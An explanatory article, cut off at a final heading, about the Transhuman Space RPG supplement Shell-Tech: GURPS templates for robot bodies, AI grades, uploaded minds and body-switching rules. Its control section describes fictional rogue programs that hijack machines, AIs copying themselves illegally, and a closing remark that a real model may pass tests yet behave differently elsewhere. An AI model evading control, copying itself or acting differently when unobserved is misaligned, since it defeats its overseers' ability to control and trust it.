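# Transhuman Space: Shell-Tech and the game's rules for machine minds in robot bodies

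## What is Shell-Tech, and how does it describe a robot body?

*Transhuman Space: Shell-Tech* is a 32-page PDF catalogue of robot bodies for *Transhuman Space*, a tabletop role-playing game about life in the Solar System in 2100. Phil Masters wrote it, and Steve Jackson Games, the game's American publisher, released it in December 2007. Each entry gives the statistics for one type of machine, so that players can play as one or meet one during the story.

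In a tabletop role-playing game, a few people make up a story together. One of them, the game master or GM, describes the world and plays everybody in it except the heroes. Each of the others plays one hero and says what that hero tries to do. When the outcome is in doubt, the players roll dice, and the chances depend on numbers they set when they created their characters.

*Transhuman Space* takes those numbers from GURPS, the Generic Universal RolePlaying System. A player builds a character on a budget of character points. Useful traits cost points, and handicaps give points back. The four basic attributes are strength (ST), dexterity (DX), intelligence (IQ) and health (HT), and an ordinary human has 10 in each. To attempt something difficult, the player rolls three six-sided dice and needs a total no higher than the relevant score. A score of 10 succeeds half the time and a score of 14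 about 91% of the time, so a few extra levels make a big difference and cost points accordingly.

A template is a package of traits with a single point value. Fantasy games use templates for elves and dwarves, and *Transhuman Space* uses them for genetically altered humans, animals with enhanced minds, robots, and software.

The summary on Steve Jackson Games' *Transhuman Space* page describes a world in 2100 where humans have colonized the Solar System, China and America struggle over Mars, the Royal Navy patrols the asteroid belt, and computers that can think demand human rights. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Transhuman Space* (2025) entry traces the setting to cyberpunk and its successors, among them Bruce Sterling's novel *Schismatrix* (1985) and the animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995). According to the entry, no Singularity (a runaway leap in machine intelligence) has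 happened in this future, because the game assumes that a truly superior AI is very hard to build. This assumption suits a game, since a player could hardly play a mind far beyond human understanding.

### One robot, two templates

The rules divide what most people would call a robot into a body and a program. Steve Jackson Games' *Transhuman Space Style Guide* (2003), a set of instructions for the line's writers, defines the body, or cybershell, as a robotic body with a computer inside that various kinds of intelligence can inhabit. The intelligence is an infomorph, which may be an AI (the game has three grades) or a mind copied from a human brain. A bioshell is the living counterpart of a cybershell, a flesh body controlled by a digital mind in an implanted computer. The guide tells writers to use the word "robot" rarely, and only for a cybershell controlled by an AI, not one controlled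 by an uploaded human mind.

The novelist Charles Platt coined "infomorph" in *The Silicon Man* (1991), where a character explains it as "intelligence held in a computer memory". Platt meant a human whose consciousness scientists had transferred into a computer. The game also uses the word for minds that were not copied from humans.

Because body and mind are separate, each has its own point value. *Designer's Notes for Transhuman Space*, a December 2006 article by Masters, describes an adventurer who dies in a firefight and wakes as an uploaded mind in a humanoid robot. The robot body is worth 127 points in the fourth edition, and being an uploaded mind is worth 86. The values are independent, so a player can put the same mind into a different shell and recalculate only the body.

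A template describes a type, not a particular product. Under the style guide's conventions, "bush robot" is a template and is written in lowercase, while the Exogenesis Bushmaster is one commercial model that the template covers. The guide also says that an author should not call a wearable or stationary computer a cybershell in ordinary prose, but the rules use cybershell templates for both. For game purposes, then, a mind in a stationary computer also has a body, though one that can't move.

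### From the core book to Shell-Tech

David Pulver designed the setting and wrote the core book, which appeared in 2002 and used the third edition of the GURPS rules. Further supplements for that edition added dozens of shells. In 2004, Steve Jackson Games published a fourth edition of GURPS with different point costs, and the existing templates no longer fitted the new rules.

Masters began the repair with *Changing Times*, which went on sale in early December 2006. Thomas Weigel, announcing it on the Steve Jackson Games news page, said that a record number of customers had found and bought it the night before. The company's *Transhuman Space* catalogue describes the 74-page work as a guide for game masters combined with a conversion to the fourth edition. Masters credited the setting to Pulver and described his own contribution as mostly footnotes. He said he had converted every template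 in the core book and some from elsewhere, but had no room for the rest.

That gap was mostly in the coverage of bodies. The game has few kinds of infomorph, and Masters says *Changing Times* already covered almost all of them, but cybershells come in a "huge assortment". A second book that listed shells and little else therefore had an obvious use.

In *Call To Playtest*, Weigel (2007) asked on 27 October for volunteers to check *Shell-Tech*. Applications closed the next day, and the company expected the test to run from 29 October to 5 November, possibly with an extra week. The company especially wanted readers who could check the templates' arithmetic. Steve Jackson Games' *Previously Shipped* list gives the release date as 10 December 2007, six weeks after the planned start of the playtest. The dates 2002–2003, sometimes wrongly given for *Shell-Tech*, belong to the early third edition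 books.

The entry for Shell-Tech in Steve Jackson Games' *Transhuman Space* catalogue lists some of the book's designs. The older designs that Masters converted include the Medusa, a cybernetic hairstyle; the Jump RATS, a deadly spacefaring machine; and the Cetapod, a gigantic bioshell. The new designs include the Cybertool, which the user wears on the wrist; the C-Brown robot gardener, presumably named after the landscape gardener Capability Brown; the life-saving Medevac Shell; and the Zero-G Stevedore. The hairstyle and the wrist tool belong in a list of robot bodies because of the exception for wearable computers.

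According to the same entry, the book requires *Changing Times*. Shell-Tech is a catalogue of bodies, so a reader who wants to know what sort of mind the robot gardener can have, or how that mind thinks, has to look in the earlier books.

Steve Jackson Games' *Errata* (2013) corrects some arithmetic that the playtesters missed, raising the Zero-G Stevedore from 327 points to 363 and lowering the standard Gorgon II from 71 to 67. The other corrections are smaller. The Swarmdozer should have wheels instead of tracks, and the Seeker Missile's cable connection should include video, which its price already covered. The Gorgon II's four-point change hardly matters, but the Stevedore's 36-point change does because that many points would be enough for a built-in weapon, as the next example shows.

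### The wingbot, line by line

The wingbot is a small flying robot from *Fifth Wave*, a third edition supplement by Jon Zeigler. Masters converted it to the fourth edition in his 2006 article, a year before Shell-Tech, to show game masters how to do such conversions themselves. It weighs 45 pounds and takes 240 points to build. Grouping its traits by purpose shows how those points are divided.

| Group | Traits | Points |
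| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength, agility, toughness | ST −4 (−40), DX +4 (80), HT +2 (20), one hit point fewer (−2) | 58 |
| Senses | Telescopic (20), peripheral (15), night (9) and acute vision (6); sense of direction (4) | 54 |
| Movement | Flight (21), extra speed in the air (31) and on the ground (20) | 72 |
| Communications | Laser (15), radio with video (14), cable with video (7) | 36 |
| Built-in stunner | Electric shock at touching distance | 36 |
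| Other hardware | Machine (25), armor (9), air filter (5), payload space (5), low fuel use (4), temperature tolerance (3) | 51 |
| Accessories | Drug injector (1), small computer (1) | 2 |
| Handicaps | Mute (−25), needs fuel (−20), Cybershell Body (−15), no smell or taste (−5), maintenance (−4) | −69 |
| Total | | 240 |

The wingbot has ST 6, DX 14 and HT 12, compared with a human's 10 in each, so it is weak and very nimble. Dexterity takes the most points, at 20 a level. Hit points measure how much damage a body can take. The third edition version had 2, which Masters thought too few for a 45-pound machine when the buzzbot, a 5-pound flying shell, has 3. He therefore gave the wingbot 5, one less than its strength.

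Many of the point values in the table include percentage adjustments. An enhancement raises a trait's value, and a limitation lowers it. For example, the stunner halves the protection of the target's armor, which adds 50%, but works only at very close range, which subtracts 30%. The net change of +20% raises its basic value from 30 points to 36.

Flight was harder to describe because the original wingbot could operate for two hours in the air or thirty on the ground, and GURPS has no single trait for that. Masters gave the machine low fuel consumption, then put a condition on its flying traits that changes this to high consumption while it is airborne. The difference between the two is worth 24 points, so the condition earns a 24% discount on those traits. Two levels of air speed, which would normally cost 40 points, cost 31 after rounding up. Flight itself has two further limitations, because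 the machine can't hover and has small wings, and these bring its total discount to 49%. Strictly, the rules allow only 24 hours on the ground, and Masters leaves the other six to the game master.

Masters also had to work out the wingbot's power supply. *Fifth Wave* mentioned batteries but gave the wingbot filtered lungs, which a battery-powered machine would not need. He concluded that it must run on a fuel cell, which uses oxygen from the atmosphere to generate electricity. The template therefore includes −20 for a "diet" of hydrogen or refined hydrocarbon fuel. The need for oxygen would also make a wingbot useless on the airless surface of the Moon, although the template doesn't mention this.

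The handicaps are the most informative group of traits for a mind that has to live in the wingbot. It has no voice, so it must talk by radio, laser or cable. It cannot smell or taste. Once a month it needs two people with skills in electronics and mechanics to service it. Cybershell Body is a standard package for robot shells, and Masters prints only its point value, −15, without listing the parts. The negative value means that the rules count the package, on balance, as a drawback to the occupant. Machine, a separate package worth +25, more than offsets it. Another feature, worth zero points, is that all wingbots of the same model look very much alike.

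The table deliberately has no entry for intelligence. A cybershell template changes strength, dexterity and health, while IQ comes from the infomorph. By contrast, the template for the free meme, a rogue program that Masters converts in the same article, lowers IQ by two and does not change the physical attributes.

The only part of the wingbot that supports thinking is its small computer, a one-point accessory like the drug injector. The computer limits which minds can run in the body, because a more capable mind needs a more capable computer. Masters judges that it can just about run some fully sapient software, and only with expensive high-end options. He expects most players to use the wingbot as a tool or a remote-controlled drone, since it is too flimsy and has too few features to be anyone's main body. That seems right, and its high point value is another reason. The adventurer in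 his example is worth 153 points in total at one stage of her career, while the wingbot is worth 240 without a mind installed.

### What a shell costs in dollars

Character points measure how useful a body is to a character, not how much money it costs. For the third edition books, the Steve Jackson Games style guide told authors to calculate the price in year 2100 dollars by squaring the template's point cost and rounding to a fairly even number, with a minimum of $100. Authors could adjust the price if it looked unrealistic. A shell that could pass for human cost five times as much because of its lifelike exterior.

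In the third edition, a 100-point shell costs 100 × 100, or $10,000, and a version that passes for human costs $50,000. A 200-point shell costs $40,000, because doubling the points quadruples the price.

The guide prices living bodies differently. A bioroid, an artificial humanoid of flesh and blood, costs $75,000 plus $1,000 per point, so a 100-point bioroid costs $175,000, more than seventeen times the price of the plain shell. By these formulas, the machine stays cheaper until both reach about 1,070 points. The comparison is a little unfair, since a bioroid comes with a brain and a shell needs an infomorph. Still, the price difference fits the setting, where cybershells are everywhere, according to the publisher's blurb for Shell-Tech.

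Squaring the wingbot's 240 points would give a meaningless price, because 240 is a fourth edition total and the formula belongs to the third. For a fourth edition design, it is safer to use the price printed in its entry. The price of the Ghola, which dates from 2078 in the game's history, was missing from Shell-Tech until Steve Jackson Games supplied it in the 2013 errata. It is listed as "$250,000 + computer", so the computer costs extra.

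## How do the rules describe a machine mind and let it change bodies?

A player who has chosen a cybershell still needs an infomorph to run in it. The game's three grades of AI are nonsapient (NAI), low-sapient (LAI) and sapient (SAI).

### The three grades of AI

According to *transformative tech AI ghosts* (2018), a gamer's blog post about AI in science fiction settings, an NAI can learn but can't reason, and it has no initiative, empathy or creativity. An LAI has initiative and empathy but is less creative than a human. An SAI is self-aware and has human-level creativity. The blogger finds creativity hard to define, which is a problem for the scheme because creativity is the main difference between an LAI and an SAI.

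The fan-written GURPS Wiki explains the lower grades with a character in a video game. If an NAI runs the character, it always greets the player at the door. An LAI has some model of the world and some expectations about it, so it might improvise a remark about the player's difficult journey. The wiki also lists smart tools as a use for NAIs and city planning as a job for the most advanced SAIs. In an example from *Shell Games* (Masters, 2003), an engineer has an LAI as her secretary and an NAI to look after spare hardware.

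In Transhuman Space, "sapient" means able to reason and "sentient" means self-aware, according to Steve Jackson Games' style guide. A dog or a spider is sentient, a human is sapient, and a tree is neither. The guide also counts bioroids, SAIs and LAIs as sapient, so only NAIs, of the three AI grades, are not.

The sources agree less on the meaning of "self-aware." The guide counts spiders as self-aware, while the blog post reserves the term for SAIs. Masters says the free meme, the rogue program whose template he modeled on the NAI-4, is not self-aware. By the guide's definition, this makes the program less sentient than a spider, even though it can infiltrate a computer network. Presumably the guide uses the term for awareness of one's surroundings, and the rules use it for something closer to a sense of self.

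The rules turn such descriptions into traits with point values, as they do for bodies. RPGnet's *GURPS Templates*, an unofficial fan conversion to the fourth edition, builds an SAI-7 for 71 points. Its most valuable trait is an enhanced sense of time (45 points). It never sleeps (20), has a backup in case it dies (20), is gifted at mathematics (20) and has a photographic memory (10). Its IQ is one below the human average (−20). It owns nothing (−25), is compulsively honest (−10) and is Reprogrammable (−10), so whoever holds its control codes can rewrite or command it. A few minor traits make up the rest.

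### Minds copied from people

A ghost is an uploaded human mind. The scan that records the brain also destroys it, so a *Transhuman Space* character has to die to become a ghost. According to the blog post, this is the reason for the name. In *Eclipse Phase*, a later role-playing game, people can copy their minds without dying, send the copies on different errands and merge them later.

The shadow is the other infomorph derived from people. The style guide lists it beside ghosts and AIs but doesn't define it, and the fan conversion has no template for it.

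A ghost needs few traits of its own, because most of its abilities come from the person it used to be. RPGnet's version has a digital mind (5 points), a backup (20) and an intellect that doesn't decline with age (4), with no adjustment to IQ. These add up to 29 points, while the ghost in Masters's 2006 article is worth 86, so the fan templates are better evidence of how the rules work than of the official point values.

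### Complexity

The 7 in "SAI-7" is the program's Complexity. Computers also have a Complexity rating, and a mind can run only on a computer whose rating is at least as high as its own. The letters describe how the mind thinks and don't affect this requirement, so an LAI-7 and an SAI-7 both need a computer of Complexity 7 or higher.

RPGnet's fourth edition figures show how the ratings fit together:

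| Mind | Computer needed | IQ | Points | Price of the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAI-7 | Complexity 7 | 9 | 71 | $50,000 |
| SAI-8 | Complexity 8 | 10 | 91 | $100,000 |
| SAI-9 | Complexity 9 | 11 | 111 | $200,000 |
| SAI-10 | Complexity 10 | 12 | 131 | $400,000 |
| Ghost | Complexity 7 | The person's own | 29 | $50,000 |

Each extra point of an SAI's IQ costs 20 character points and doubles the price in dollars. The price of the computer also rises steeply. In the third edition, the cheapest computer for a cyberdoll, a robot that looks human, has Complexity 5 and costs $100. A compact one with Complexity 7 costs $20,000.

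A capable computer can be small if the buyer pays enough. Masters once unofficially suggested an upgrade that would add two to a computer's Complexity for 500 times the price. He noted that government agents could then wear fully sapient sunglasses, at $200,000 a pair.

### Does a cleverer mind need a better computer?

In the table, an SAI's IQ rises with its Complexity. In *Transhuman Space* this is only the usual pattern, and an individual mind can depart from it. Pulver and Peters's *GURPS Ultra-Tech*, the fourth edition's general book on future technology, has a firm rule tying an AI's IQ to its Complexity. Pulver had left that rule out when he designed *Transhuman Space*.

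Masters prefers the game without the rule, although he admits that its absence sometimes confuses people. He gives the example of two uploads made from human brains of similar size, one of which belonged to a smarter person. Under the *Ultra-Tech* rule, the smarter person's upload is a more complex program and takes up more space. Masters sees no reason for this difference, since both scans recorded about the same amount of brain. If complexity has to depend on IQ, he thinks it would make more sense to use the average IQ of the species.

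The blog post *A.I Characters in GURPS* (2020) describes a looser general GURPS rule, under which a digital mind needs a Complexity of at least half its IQ. The upload of someone with an IQ of 10, for example, would need Complexity 5. A ghost in *Transhuman Space* has Complexity 7, which satisfies the general rule up to an IQ of 14, so the two rules would conflict only for uploads of exceptionally intelligent people.

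Masters seems to be right about uploads. His argument is weaker for AIs designed from scratch, because they aren't based on a brain of fixed size, and a more intelligent one might well need more computing power. The game's usual pattern allows for that but doesn't require it.

*Ultra-Tech* also sorts AIs into different categories, which Masters roughly translates. An NAI corresponds to a "dedicated" AI or a simple "non-volitional" one, an LAI to an advanced non-volitional AI, and an SAI to a "volitional" one, which has a will of its own. He recommends keeping the setting's own rules for a *Transhuman Space* campaign.

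A drone that a person operates remotely doesn't need any of these minds, but the rules still require something in the mind's place. In *Changing Times*, Masters used a template called Minimal Software. He gave it Complexity 1, assuming that it handles only security protocols while other systems keep the machine stable. *Ultra-Tech* gives drone software Complexity 3, apparently because that software does more to look after the body. Masters lets the reader choose between the two values.

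### What Tanith Hecate keeps when she dies

In Masters's 2006 article, an adventurer named Tanith Hecate dies and wakes up in a robot. Her points, all from the fourth edition, show which parts of a character belong to the body and which to the mind.

Before her last fight as a human, Tanith is worth 173 points. Her body accounts for 87 of these: 27 for being a Tennin, a genetically engineered type of human, and 60 for extra strength and health. Data pirates shoot her dead on an abandoned space habitat, and her partner, Grimalkin, rushes the corpse to a hospital for uploading. Grimalkin can't afford a new body, so she has a cyberdoll repaired that the pair had captured earlier. It is worth 127 points, 40 more than the body Tanith lost. Being a ghost adds 86, Tanith earned 1 point during the adventure, and a debt for the work takes away 2:

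173 + 40 + 86 + 1 − 2 = 298

Nothing else in the sum changes, so she keeps her IQ and her skills. Her point total is 125 higher dead than alive. By comparison, she had just received 2 points for foiling an assassin with one hand. Masters follows Pulver's idea of Mutable Point Totals, which says a character's total may jump or fall with events in the story, and he urges nervous game masters to embrace the jumps. A stricter game might make her player save up the 125 points first.

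The arithmetic assumes that the ghost is still Tanith, and players persistently disagree about this. According to *transformative tech AI ghosts*, they argued about it so much that the only permanently pinned thread on the publisher's *Transhuman Space* forum was a discussion of the question, which kept the argument out of other threads. The blogger gives the example of a fatal car accident after which doctors restore the victim from last night's backup. Nobody else can tell the restored person from the original, but the person in the car has still stopped experiencing anything.

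### Owning several bodies

Tanith moves once, in an emergency, but a digital mind could also own several bodies and move between them as needed. In *Shell Games*, Masters imagines one that lives in a stationary computer with a fast connection and uses a mobile shell for adventures and a cyberdoll for social occasions. The article's rules and numbers are for the third edition.

In the third edition core book, a player had to buy a trait called Vessel for each extra body. Emergency space on a mainframe cost 21 points, and a cyberdoll cost 200. Masters thought this far too expensive, given the practical limits on transferring a mind. Vessel also seemed redundant to him, because a program with access to another computer could logically move there whether or not its player had bought the trait.

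He proposed scrapping it. Under his optional rule, a digital mind can transfer free of charge to any cybershell for which it holds full access codes. The only limits are the shell's processing power and available storage, which the GM tracks.

The spare bodies still cost points, because the player buys them as programmed allies, which are companion AIs programmed to be loyal. Such companions are normal equipment in 2100. In *Designer's Notes*, a 2002 article about a book of ready-made characters, Masters points out that a hero can have one implanted in the skull and wear another as part of a costume.

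Masters had to make allies more reliable before using them as spare bodies. An ally's point cost in GURPS depends partly on how often it is available, and the best rating was a roll of 15 or less on three dice. That roll succeeds about 95% of the time, so even an implanted computer would be unavailable in roughly one game session in twenty. The core book suggested that it might be fighting off viruses or doing the hero's taxes. Masters replied that people in 2003 would not put up with such an unreliable computer. He added a rating called Infallibly Present, which multiplies the ally's cost by four, and suggested limiting it to programmed allies because living companions fall ill and have business of their own.

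A spare body then becomes an ally run by a simple caretaker AI, usually an NAI-4, which handles diagnostics and housekeeping while the owner is elsewhere. This way, a cyberdoll takes 40 points instead of 200, and a mainframe takes 8 instead of 21.

Masters included two rules to stop players from abusing the discount for allies. Without them, a player could build a character around a weak shell and then acquire a much better one at the discount. Under the first rule, the most valuable shell that the mind can enter always counts as its main body, and the player pays full price for it. Under the second, a player who wants an even more powerful ally has to explain why the character can't move into it, perhaps because the software is incompatible.

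The other loophole is that a player could buy a shell with a computer for an NAI-4 caretaker and expect it to hold the SAI-7 owner, which needs far more computing power. Masters makes the player pay the difference in dollars. If a cyberdoll's caretaker needs only the $100 computer but the cyberdoll has the $20,000 model, the owner owes $19,900.

### HEUROS-EPSILON's wardrobe

Masters tests the rules on HEUROS-EPSILON, an SAI-7 with citizenship who works as a consultant engineer. She normally lives on a microframe, a fairly small computer in secure rented storage in Strasbourg. For hands-on work she has a Volkspider, a cheap robot with six legs and two arms. She also owns a cyberdoll, which she wears to parties and to meetings with clients who would rather not deal with a computer.

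Her player first has to identify her main body, which is the one worth the most points. The microframe is worth −44 points, the Volkspider 71 and the cyberdoll 170, so the cyberdoll is her main body even though she spends most of her time in Strasbourg.

The other two shells come with her assistants. Her secretary, an LAI-7 with 15 points of skills, runs on the microframe. It is worth 21 points as a character and costs her 8 points as an Infallibly Present ally. An NAI-4 with 7 points of skills looks after the Volkspider. Together they are worth 53 points and cost her 16.

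She therefore gets two usable shells and two assistants for 24 points. She must also spend $39,900 on a better computer for the Volkspider, because HEUROS needs Complexity 7, while the NAI-4 would need only a cheap computer. Masters lists no such charge for the microframe, presumably because her secretary already needs a computer that good.

Under the old rules, HEUROS would pay 106 points for the two shells as Vessels and would have no assistants. Her player could instead take the shells as allies, but then the GM would have to decide whether HEUROS could download herself into them, the same move Masters allowed.

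The fourth edition offers another way to set the point cost of changing bodies. Masters's free meme has a digital version of Possession, the GURPS trait for taking over another body. This trait adds 60 points to the cost of the mind, however many shells it can use. RPGnet's conversion goes back to counting each body, so the player adds the point cost of every computer, bioshell and cybershell to that of the mind. Under that rule, HEUROS's total would include all of her shells.

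## How does the game keep machine minds under control, and how does control fail?

In his unofficial notes on tekeli.li, Masters calls infomorphs the obvious area of social control in *Transhuman Space*. In the game's version of 2100, designers build obedience into an AI's mind, most societies require certain rules in its code, and hunters delete copies that shouldn't exist.

### Obedience as a handicap

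On the character sheet, the main trait for this is Reprogrammable, which gives a mind a master, namely whoever holds its control codes.

Slave Mentality is a separate, harsher trait. A character who has it lacks initiative and is nearly helpless without orders. A Reprogrammable mind without Slave Mentality may interpret an order creatively as long as it keeps to either the letter or the spirit, so it can exploit careless wording. A mind with both traits has to do exactly what the master said, so it can't correct a bad order.

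The Automaton package contains Slave Mentality and several other handicaps, including a lack of curiosity and no sense of humor. It suits an NAI, the lowest grade of AI. The SAI-7 in RPGnet's fan conversion has Reprogrammable but not Automaton or Slave Mentality, so its owner can give it orders but it still thinks for itself.

Because these are all handicaps, a freer mind takes more points to play. Without Reprogrammable (−10), RPGnet's fourth edition SAI-7 would take 81 points instead of 71.

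The SAI-7 has another −10 points from Honesty, which in GURPS mostly means obeying the law. Steve Jackson Games' *GURPS Disads1*, a list of handicaps from an early version of the rules, describes an honest character as someone who compulsively obeys the law and tries to make others obey it too. In a place with little or no law, the character behaves as though the laws of home still applied. An SAI from Earth would therefore keep following Earth's laws on a lawless asteroid. An honest AI implanted in a smuggler's skull would presumably keep urging the smuggler to obey the law.

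In that early version, a character faced with an unreasonable law may roll against IQ to see the "need" to break it. The roll succeeds 37.5% of the time for a mind with an IQ of 9 and 74% of the time for one with an IQ of 12, so smarter AIs are less reliable at obeying such laws.

Removing both Honesty and Reprogrammable from RPGnet's SAI-7 raises its total to 91 points, the same as an ordinary SAI-8. A player with 91 points can choose either a mind with an IQ of 9 that doesn't have to obey anyone, or one with an IQ of 10 that must obey the law and its owner. A player short of points can therefore gain some by giving up the character's freedom.

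RPGnet's ghost template has neither trait, presumably because nobody designed the mind and the person it came from may not have been especially law-abiding. So society has to control ghosts from the outside, as it controls people.

### Required code and the ban on copying

According to William Stoddard's *A High-Tech Sandbox* in Black Gate, most societies in the setting fear an AI takeover, so they insist that an AI's code include a requirement to obey the law and a specific ban on copying itself. Xoxhunters, named after the game's word for an extra copy of a mind, track down and delete unauthorized copies, and popular drama series portray them as heroes.

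An SAI has Honesty, seemingly because it must obey the law. RPGnet's version has no trait for the prohibition on copying, so a player has to know about it from the setting.

The ban on copying doesn't stop a mind from moving between shells, as Masters notes in *Shell Games*. Backups seem to be allowed too. In RPGnet's description of ghosts, copies become illegal when more than one is conscious. Tanith Hecate, the adventurer who woke up as a ghost in a cyberdoll, could keep a backup of herself, but waking it while she was still running would create a xox.

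In *Notes on "Xoxing" in Transhuman Space* (2011), Masters makes the law sound less strict than Stoddard does. He admits that the meaning of "xoxing" has drifted. On a strict reading of the core book, any copying of an AI can count as xoxing, legal or not, and only copying ghosts is a really serious crime. Many people, including Masters, had come to assume that almost any unrestrained copying of AIs was illegal.

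Masters then tries to infer what the law should cover from its purpose. The public doesn't want "loopy digital sapients" multiplying until they take over the Web by sheer numbers and all demand the vote. That worry applies to ghosts, who are citizens in most places, and to any SAI with citizenship. An NAI won't ask for a vote, so copying one is mainly a copyright problem, more serious if the software is expensive. He concludes that illegal xoxing, strictly speaking, may cover only ghosts and citizen SAIs.

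Both accounts can be right. A government could make manufacturers build a copying ban into every AI and still treat copying a cheap one as ordinary piracy. Masters is also describing slang, which he says is why the word is fuzzy.

Even where copying is a minor offense, it frightens people. A compliant AI should have solid copy protection and no wish to duplicate itself, so if it does copy itself, people will suspect that it has become "emergent", meaning it has developed a will its designers never intended. People in 2100 tell horror stories in which such an AI copies itself into many shells and turns all the smart devices nearby against its victims. Besides limiting AIs, the ban therefore helps owners detect emergence, since a second copy is easier to notice than a change in the first one's motives.

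Shadows, which are AIs that emulate human personalities, alarm people most. The public knows that they share human flaws and that nobody has programmed them for honesty. Masters says that when a shadow copies itself, people become alarmed, and some hear an actual alarm in their heads from implants that monitor the news channels for them.

Enforcement is weaker far from Earth. In his 2003 notes on *Deep Beyond*, a supplement about the outer Solar System, Pulver writes that the authorities on Earth fear copies of sapient minds because they could lead to a nonhuman population explosion. In the outer system, humans are scarce and there is plenty of room, so a copy is a welcome extra worker. Pulver compares this to old attitudes toward illegal migrant labor, which officially doesn't exist although the economy often depends on it.

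Pulver also considered a smuggling ring for *Deep Beyond*. Its members would run "amateur" radio astronomy dishes in Earth orbit and secretly use them to beam ghosts, including dissidents, criminals and xoxes, to hidden receivers in the asteroid belt. He decided this was a bit far-fetched and that too few people would need the service. The labor shortage is a more convincing threat to the ban because it gives ordinary employers a reason to ignore the ban.

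### The free meme

Some programs never had the required code. One is the free meme, a rogue program that Masters modeled on the NAI-4. Its makers usually want it to be as hard to control as possible, and his 36-point fourth edition template changes the parts that make an NAI obedient.

| Group | Traits | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic mind | IQ −2 (−40), AI package without Reprogrammable (42), enhanced time sense (45), no mental aging (4) | 51 |
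| Resolve | Indomitable (15), Unfazeable (15), Single-Minded (5) | 35 |
| Taking over machines | Digital Possession | 60 |
| Skills | Computer Operation (8), a choice of others (12) | 20 |
| Personality | Automaton without Slave Mentality (−45), fanaticism or obsession (−15) | −60 |
| Circumstances | No money (−25), needs another AI (−25), Subjugated (−20) | −70 |
| Total | | 36 |

Two of the entries are the standard AI package without Reprogrammable and the standard Automaton package without Slave Mentality. Without Reprogrammable, a free meme has no master. Losing Slave Mentality matters just as much in practice, because a fugitive program that waited for orders wouldn't stay free for long.

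A free meme doesn't have to obey its maker, but it has a fixed purpose and so has little choice about what it wants. The player or GM chooses whether that purpose is fanaticism, extreme fanaticism or a long-term obsession. The obsession has a rating of 9, so the program can resist it on a roll of 9 or less, or 37.5% of the time. The program is also Indomitable, so outsiders will find it very difficult to persuade or intimidate, and Unfazeable, so it doesn't scare.

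It isn't especially bright, either, with an IQ of 8. Its skill at operating computers is 11, which succeeds 62.5% of the time. The other 12 points of skills determine how it breaks in. It may be good at programming, at communications equipment, or at fast-talking somebody to get through. The third edition version had Computer Hacking instead. The fourth edition classes that skill as cinematic, so Masters allows it only in less realistic games. A GM can also let the player spend those 12 points on useful contacts or on knowledge of access codes and back doors.

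A free meme's greatest weakness is that it always needs another AI on the same system to run the computer, whereas an ordinary AI can serve as its shell's operating system. The third edition represented this with a trait called Parasite. The fourth edition no longer has that trait, so Masters replaced it with a Dependency worth −25 points, the value for something very common that the character needs constantly. AI-run systems are everywhere in 2100, so a free meme can easily find a host.

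If the managing AI shuts down, the standard rule takes away one hit point per minute, which could represent systems in the shell failing one by one. In the wingbot, a small flying robot with 5 hit points, the program would be down to zero hit points in five minutes. Masters also offers a gentler rule, under which the shell stops until someone installs and reboots a suitable AI. Under either rule, the owner of an infected machine can defend against the infection by switching off the legitimate AI, although this also disables the machine.

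Some free memes are Reprogrammable. Their creators may have wanted a way to bring them back under control, or may have copied a standard NAI design too closely. If the trait is worth −10 points, as RPGnet lists it, such a program would total 26 points instead of 36. Most people who create free memes on purpose leave the trait out, presumably so that no one else can find the codes, but they also lose their own way to call the program back.

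Free memes also vary more than properly designed AIs. Many have additional mental handicaps. The Automaton package includes a lack of curiosity, but some free memes have lost this trait and take an intense, erratic interest in the world. A few can read the memories of whatever they take over.

The −20 for being Subjugated normally applies to a slave or servant, and Masters says that a free meme is an unusual case. Nobody except possibly its creator thinks of it as a servant, and it has more freedom of action than most subjugated characters. But nearly everyone considers it a nuisance or a deadly menace and would probably delete it without hesitation.

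### Lost codes and leftover weapons

Control can also fail when nobody meant to give it up. In his 2002 article about ready-made characters, Masters describes a team he had no room for in the book. Joe M'Duro, a young man from a remote African village, works as a security guard for Steve Hollick, a wealthy South African computer expert. His partner, Rolphie, is a dog with enhanced intelligence. One night, attackers destroy the guardhouse with a missile, flatten the main house and kill Hollick. Joe and Rolphie crawl out of the rubble.

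Rolphie has an implant running an SAI-7 called Gellert, presumably named after Gelert, the faithful hound of Welsh legend. Gellert talks Joe through rescuing another SAI-7, APHRA-3, from a house system that they can briefly restart on battery power. APHRA-3 was one of Hollick's research assistants and now runs on Joe's wearable computer.

Both AIs have the third edition's version of Reprogrammable with a limitation called "No Master". Their control codes are lost, as far as anyone knows, so nobody can command them. Masters explains that a handicap that could never cause trouble shouldn't give any points back, so the GM must be free to assume that the codes are on file somewhere. Hollick's killers might find them, for example, and take control of the AI in the team's dog.

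For now, the two AIs behave well for their own reasons. Gellert has a Sense of Duty to its close associates (−5 points), and APHRA-3 is as determined as Joe to find out why its creator died. These motives are weaker protection than a control code, because Joe can't order either AI to do anything. APHRA-3 has secrets worth −20 points and won't talk about what it knows about Hollick's work, but a master with the codes could make it answer.

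The autonomous kill vehicles left over from the Pacific War are far more dangerous. In that war, the Transpacific Socialist Alliance, a bloc that wants information to be free, fought China and several other powers. Steve Jackson Games' description of *Spacecraft of the Solar System*, a 2002 supplement by Kenneth Peters, calls the vehicles rogue, artificially intelligent spacecraft with "built-in bloodlust". Bloodlust is also a GURPS handicap for characters who want their enemies dead and not just beaten, so the phrase may refer to that trait.

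Somebody designed the weapons to be aggressive for the war, so their aggression isn't a malfunction. The failure is that they remained at large after the war with nobody controlling them. Stoddard used the same history in his second campaign, a horror story in which several of the heroes had known each other since the postwar cleanup of autonomous war machines. Nearly all of the campaign's inhuman threats turned out to be products of technology.

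A rogue AI can also be a smaller problem. One of the six characters in Masters' collection *The Pyramid Personnel* is a rogue AI whose "sociopathic pranks" the heroes may have to suffer, according to Steve Jackson Games' online shop.

In all these cases, the GM knows exactly what is wrong, because the character sheet shows whether an AI has Reprogrammable. Developers of real AI in 2026 have no such sheet. They train a model to follow instructions and then have to test whether the training worked, and a model that behaves well in the tests may still behave differently elsewhere. The free meme and the lost codes are therefore poor guides to this problem, since somebody left out the control in one case and lost it in the other. Masters's emergent AI is a better guide, because its owner believes it is obedient until it starts making copies of itself.

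## What legal rights do machine minds have in the game's world?

Neither an AI's Complexity nor its IQ determines whether somebody may own it. In *Nonhuman Rights in the Transhuman United States* (2002), Steven Ehrbar counts the place of nonhuman minds in society among the most debated parts of the setting, and he supplies answers for the United States. His article for the game appeared in *Pyramid*, Steve Jackson Games' subscription magazine. Its court cases, laws and pressure groups are fictional, but the judges argue from the real United States Constitution.

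### The case of LOGOS

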